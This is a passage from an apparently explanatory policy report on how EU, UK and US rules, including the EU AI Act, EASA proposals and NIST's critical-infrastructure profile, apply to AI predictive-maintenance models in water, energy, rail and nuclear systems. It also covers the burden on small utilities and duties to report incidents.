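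These are still largely proposals. EASA published its first detailed specifications for consultation in November 2025 and proposed a new version of its guidance in June 2026. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the specifications to each area of aviation. In September 2026, EASA's list of recent work did not include that proposal.

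The EU AI Act treats rail similarly. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Act mostly leaves AI requirements for aircraft, trains and motor vehicles to each sector's own laws. For rail, the Act amends the interoperability directive so that future rules under that directive must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account.

European railways have a common safety method for assessing significant changes. It accepts three kinds of justification: following a recognised code of practice, comparison with a similar system already in safe use, or an explicit estimate of the risk. For a learned model, there may be no suitable code or similar system. The railway would then have to estimate the risk, and would face the same shortage of trials as the waterworks. The US track-inspection waiver instead sets conditions that restore the old inspections if results are poor.

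### Energy and water under the EU AI Act

The Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended to be a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The introductory notes give monitoring water pressure as an example.

Whether a predictive-maintenance tool qualifies depends on its use. A tool that forecasts bearing wear so that a utility can order spares probably does not qualify, because its errors mainly cost money and other protection remains. A tool that replaces the safety inspections of a pump supplying a hospital is much more likely to qualify. Tools that advise on repairs while inspections continue are the hardest to classify. The Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially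 influencing the outcome of decision making", as quoted in Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration*. If planners follow nearly every recommendation, a supplier would struggle to argue that its tool has no material influence.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on these questions in May 2026 and accepted comments until 23 July. According to Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discusson On Draft Guidelines Of Classification*, they cover critical infrastructure and confirm that classification depends on a system's intended purpose. For example, a supplier might sell a tool for ordering spares that a utility later uses to cancel safety inspections. If the new purpose makes the tool high-risk, the utility can take on the supplier's legal duties.

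These duties include risk management, control of training data, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in products covered by other EU laws. According to Mondaq, a system already in service on the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but it is unclear how this applies to public authorities, which run many waterworks.

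This exception could discourage useful updates. If regulators treated routine retraining as a significant change, a utility could avoid the new duties by not retraining an old model, even as it became less accurate. Regulators could prevent this by stating which updates count as significant and by exempting retraining that follows a procedure approved in advance.

### The NIST profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing advice on AI for all critical infrastructure. On 7 April 2026 it published a concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026). A profile applies NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework to a particular field. This one is meant to help operators choose ways to manage risk and tell suppliers what the operators need. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*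 (2026) lists energy, water and transportation among the sectors the profile will address.

One example in the note is a plant monitoring system that can resist falsified input and whose operators watch for conditions outside "verified regions of validity". For the waterworks, this would mean listing the speeds, temperatures and bearing types in the test data and marking the output as unreliable for any others. The note also lists fail-safe operation and predictable behaviour as requirements, but it gives no failure rates, test sizes or response times.

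NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the profile by early November 2026. The underlying framework is voluntary and, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, under revision, so operators can't yet use the profile in contracts. NIST did release a draft revision of a related document, the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), which adds water systems and freight rail and is open for comment until 30 November. The guide covers security, so a utility could follow it closely and still have a model that misses faults such as worn bearings.

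### Whether to make the rules binding

#### The case that existing law suffices

Safety law in sectors such as nuclear power already makes operators responsible for controlling risks, whatever technology they use. If a plant replaces an inspection with a model and a pump fails, the operator is still responsible. Separate AI rules could duplicate existing law and become outdated quickly. The NRC's review supports this view, as does research that ONR commissioned in 2021. ONR reports that the research found its approach to AI "fundamentally sound" but suggested some improvements. Both findings come from regulators or work they paid for, and nuclear power has unusually strict oversight, so the findings are weak evidence about water or local electricity networks.

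#### The case that it misses learned components

A general duty to be safe doesn't specify what evidence is enough. The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) acknowledge that existing standards were written without AI in mind and that many checks used for conventional software may be inadequate. After their first sandbox, the UK regulators wrote that there was "limited established relevant good practice" for regulating AI, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. Maintenance software can also go unreviewed because it doesn't control equipment, even though its advice changes which inspections take place.

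The law can make an operator fully responsible for a model even if engineers cannot yet prove its failure rate. A binding rule requiring that proof would in effect ban learned models or encourage misleading calculations. Rules about the rest of the system would be easier to meet and enforce. A regulator could require an automatic shutdown separate from the model, a limit on how long the model may delay an inspection, and a tested fallback, and check all three on a site visit. Voluntary advice, including the allied agencies' guidance, leaves these choices to each operator and its suppliers.

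#### The burden on small utilities

Suppose a safety case costs $120,000 to write. That is 40 cents per customer for a utility with 300,000 customers, but $40 for one with 3,000. The small utility also has less evidence. If it has ten pumps and 3% of them develop a serious fault each year, it will see about one fault every three years. Collecting the 30 trials needed for SIL 1 would then take about a century.

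A supplier could write a shared case for the model, with pooled test results, and each utility could add a short local case covering its sensors, trips, standby pumps and staff. If 20 small utilities split the cost of the shared case, each would pay $6,000 plus the cost of its local work. A mistake in the shared case would affect all 20, so a regulator should review it especially carefully. EASA's principle also helps small utilities. A utility that keeps its inspections and uses a model only for extra warnings relies less on the model, so it should need less evidence.

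### Which incidents operators must report

Most reporting duties depend on what happened to people, equipment or the service. Whether AI contributed usually makes no difference. The table gives examples.

| Who reports | Example of a reportable event | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear operator | An unplanned automatic shutdown of a running reactor | NRC |
| US electric utility | More than 50,000 customers without power for at least an hour | Department of Energy |
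| US railway | A derailment with damage above a set amount | FRA |
| US waterworks | Contamination that could quickly make people ill | State regulator and customers |
| EU airline or maintenance company | A defect that could seriously endanger an aircraft | National aviation authority or EASA |
| Supplier of high-risk AI in the EU, once those rules apply | A death, serious harm, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority |

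These reports may omit a model's part in a failure, and errors that cause no serious harm mostly go unreported. At the waterworks, the model misses about one fault a year, and the trip or a technician catches nearly all of them. If 100 waterworks used the same model, it would miss about 120 faults a year. Pooling the records of those misses could show that the model fails on one type of bearing, but staff at each site would see only one or two misses a year and might not have to tell the other sites.

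NIST has begun to examine this problem. It held a workshop with more than 400 participants in May 2026 and announced the resulting report on 2 November in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update its main guide to handling cybersecurity incidents and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. It will also look at what organisations need to share and report about AI incidents. These plans don't create a legal duty to report a missed fault.

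Utilities can start sharing such records through their contracts. A contract could require each customer to report every confirmed miss to the supplier, and the supplier to warn all other users within a set time. Each record should include the model version, the last score, the age of the sensor readings, and whether the model had changed the inspection date. Without that last item, an analyst can't tell a fault that the model merely missed from one that a cancelled inspection might have caught.
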